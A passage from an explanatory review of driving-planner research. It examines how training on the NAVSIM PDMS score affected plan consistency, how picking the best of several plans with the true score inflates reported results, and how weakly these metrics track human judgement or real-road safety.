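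The two papers agree where both measured the same thing. Zhu and colleagues also found that extended comfort fell sharply for ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive in the official two-stage test, but gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the total score showed no clear change. Fu and colleagues found no clear change for ReCogDrive in that test either, and both papers found a large gain for NoRD. The better-supported conclusion is therefore that training on PDMS made several planners better at staying on the road but much less consistent from one plan to the next. Whether EPDMS rises or falls depends on how heavily it weights that inconsistency.

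Random sampling is not the main source of the inconsistency. When Fu and colleagues averaged four sampled plans from DriveBase, their own ReCogDrive-type planner, extended comfort rose by only half a point.

### Half a metre and 87 points

Researchers can also raise a score by the way they report it. In some recent papers, a planner proposes several plans for each scene, the researchers use the true score to pick the best one, and they report the average of those plans' scores. A car on the road cannot do this, because it doesn't know the true score in advance. Fu and colleagues found that selecting from six plans per scene this way added 0.90 to 1.34 points of PDMS for most of the planners they tested. The five best earlier methods in their comparison were within 0.83 points of each other, so this choice alone could change their order.

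Much of the gain from picking the best plan comes from the pass-or-fail checks that multiply the score. In one scene, six plans from the same planner stayed within 0.46 metres of each other. Two scored about 87, and the other four scored zero because they touched the edge of the drivable area. Scenes in which nearly identical plans differed by at least 50 points made up only about 1.2% of the test set but accounted for 42% of the gain. The checks make the score strict about safety, but they also let small chance differences between plans near the boundary change the score sharply.

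### What before-and-after comparisons can establish

Most of these results come from comparing one released version of each planner from before optimisation with one from after it. Zhu and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling scenes, so the margins reflect the choice of scenes but not whether a second training run would produce the same side effects. Some pairs also differ in more than their training objective. DiffusionDriveV2, for example, is a new version of the earlier planner.

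Fu and colleagues provide firmer evidence because they did their own training. They started from two imitation-trained versions of the same planner and applied the same reinforcement learning to both. Average extended comfort fell from 86.6 to 24.6, and EPDMS from 86.8 to 81.1. The reinforcement learning very likely caused these drops.

It is less clear which part of that stage was responsible. The training reward gave progress a weight of 10, whereas PDMS gives it 5, so it didn't exactly match the reported score. The paper also didn't repeat the training with extended comfort in the reward, though it suggests this as a next step. Results from other planners are mixed. ZTRS became more consistent when its designers penalised conflicts between successive plans, which fits the idea that planners neglect what the reward omits. But HAD's successive plans agreed well even when the reward was plain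 PDMS. HAD makes only small changes to a rough path, which may keep its plans from becoming erratic. NoRD's fixed list may have the same effect.

These comparisons also don't show whether a learned reward is easier or harder to exploit than a computed one. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained the same planners on predicted and computed PDMS, but they judged the results by benchmark scores, which cannot settle the question alone. The computed reward has an obvious advantage when planners are scored on PDMS, because it is the same metric. A learned reward might be worse because a planner can exploit its errors, or better because its errors smooth out the sharp boundaries where PDMS jumps.

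Researchers could compare learned and computed rewards in a randomised experiment. They would take many copies of one planner, assign each at random to one kind of reward, and judge the results by measures that neither reward contains. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Compute is not the obstacle, at least for small planners. Fu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs took 90 to 198 GPU-hours each, so twenty runs would take fewer than 4,000.

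### Human judgement and real roads

A natural way to check optimised driving independently of its score is to ask whether people prefer it, but the existing evidence is more about the metrics than the planners. Trained drivers produced the human recordings in NAVSIM, so they should get nearly full marks on a metric that matches expert judgement. *DriveCritic* (2025) found that they do for collisions, road boundaries, driving direction, traffic lights and time to collision, but that they lose points on progress and lane keeping. A car fails the lane-keeping check if it stays more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds. In the low-scoring scenes, the drivers had often moved over slightly to leave room for something or slowed down out of caution. Training a planner to maximise EPDMS discourages both, except where the filter removes the penalty.

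PDMS has a related problem at the top of its range. In Zhu and colleagues' evaluation, the human drivers scored 0.946 on navtest, and the planner that TOAD builds on scored 0.948 before any search. Further gains can't be evidence of more human-like driving, and it would be hard to argue that a planner scoring 0.95 drives better than the people it learned from.

Direct comparisons of plans also suggest that the metrics diverge from human judgement, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. Sun and colleagues based their low figure for EPDMS's agreement with human preferences on 862 pairs from *DriveCritic*'s data. GPT-4 labelled these pairs and people then checked the labels, so the preferences are not purely human. *DriveCritic* also selected scenes by looking for problems with progress and lane keeping, where EPDMS performs worst, so the figure provides little evidence of how well EPDMS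 matches human preferences in ordinary traffic.

None of these studies asked people to compare the same planner before and after training on a score, which would be the most direct test of whether optimisation improved the driving. A few hundred pairs of simulated drives, shown without labels, would be enough to detect a large difference.

No published trial appears to have checked whether a planner with a higher PDMS, EPDMS or CARLA driving score has fewer accidents on real roads or needs fewer interventions from a safety driver. Zhu and colleagues state that their closed-loop results, which cover four seconds of non-reactive traffic at a time, do not establish how the planners would perform in the real world.
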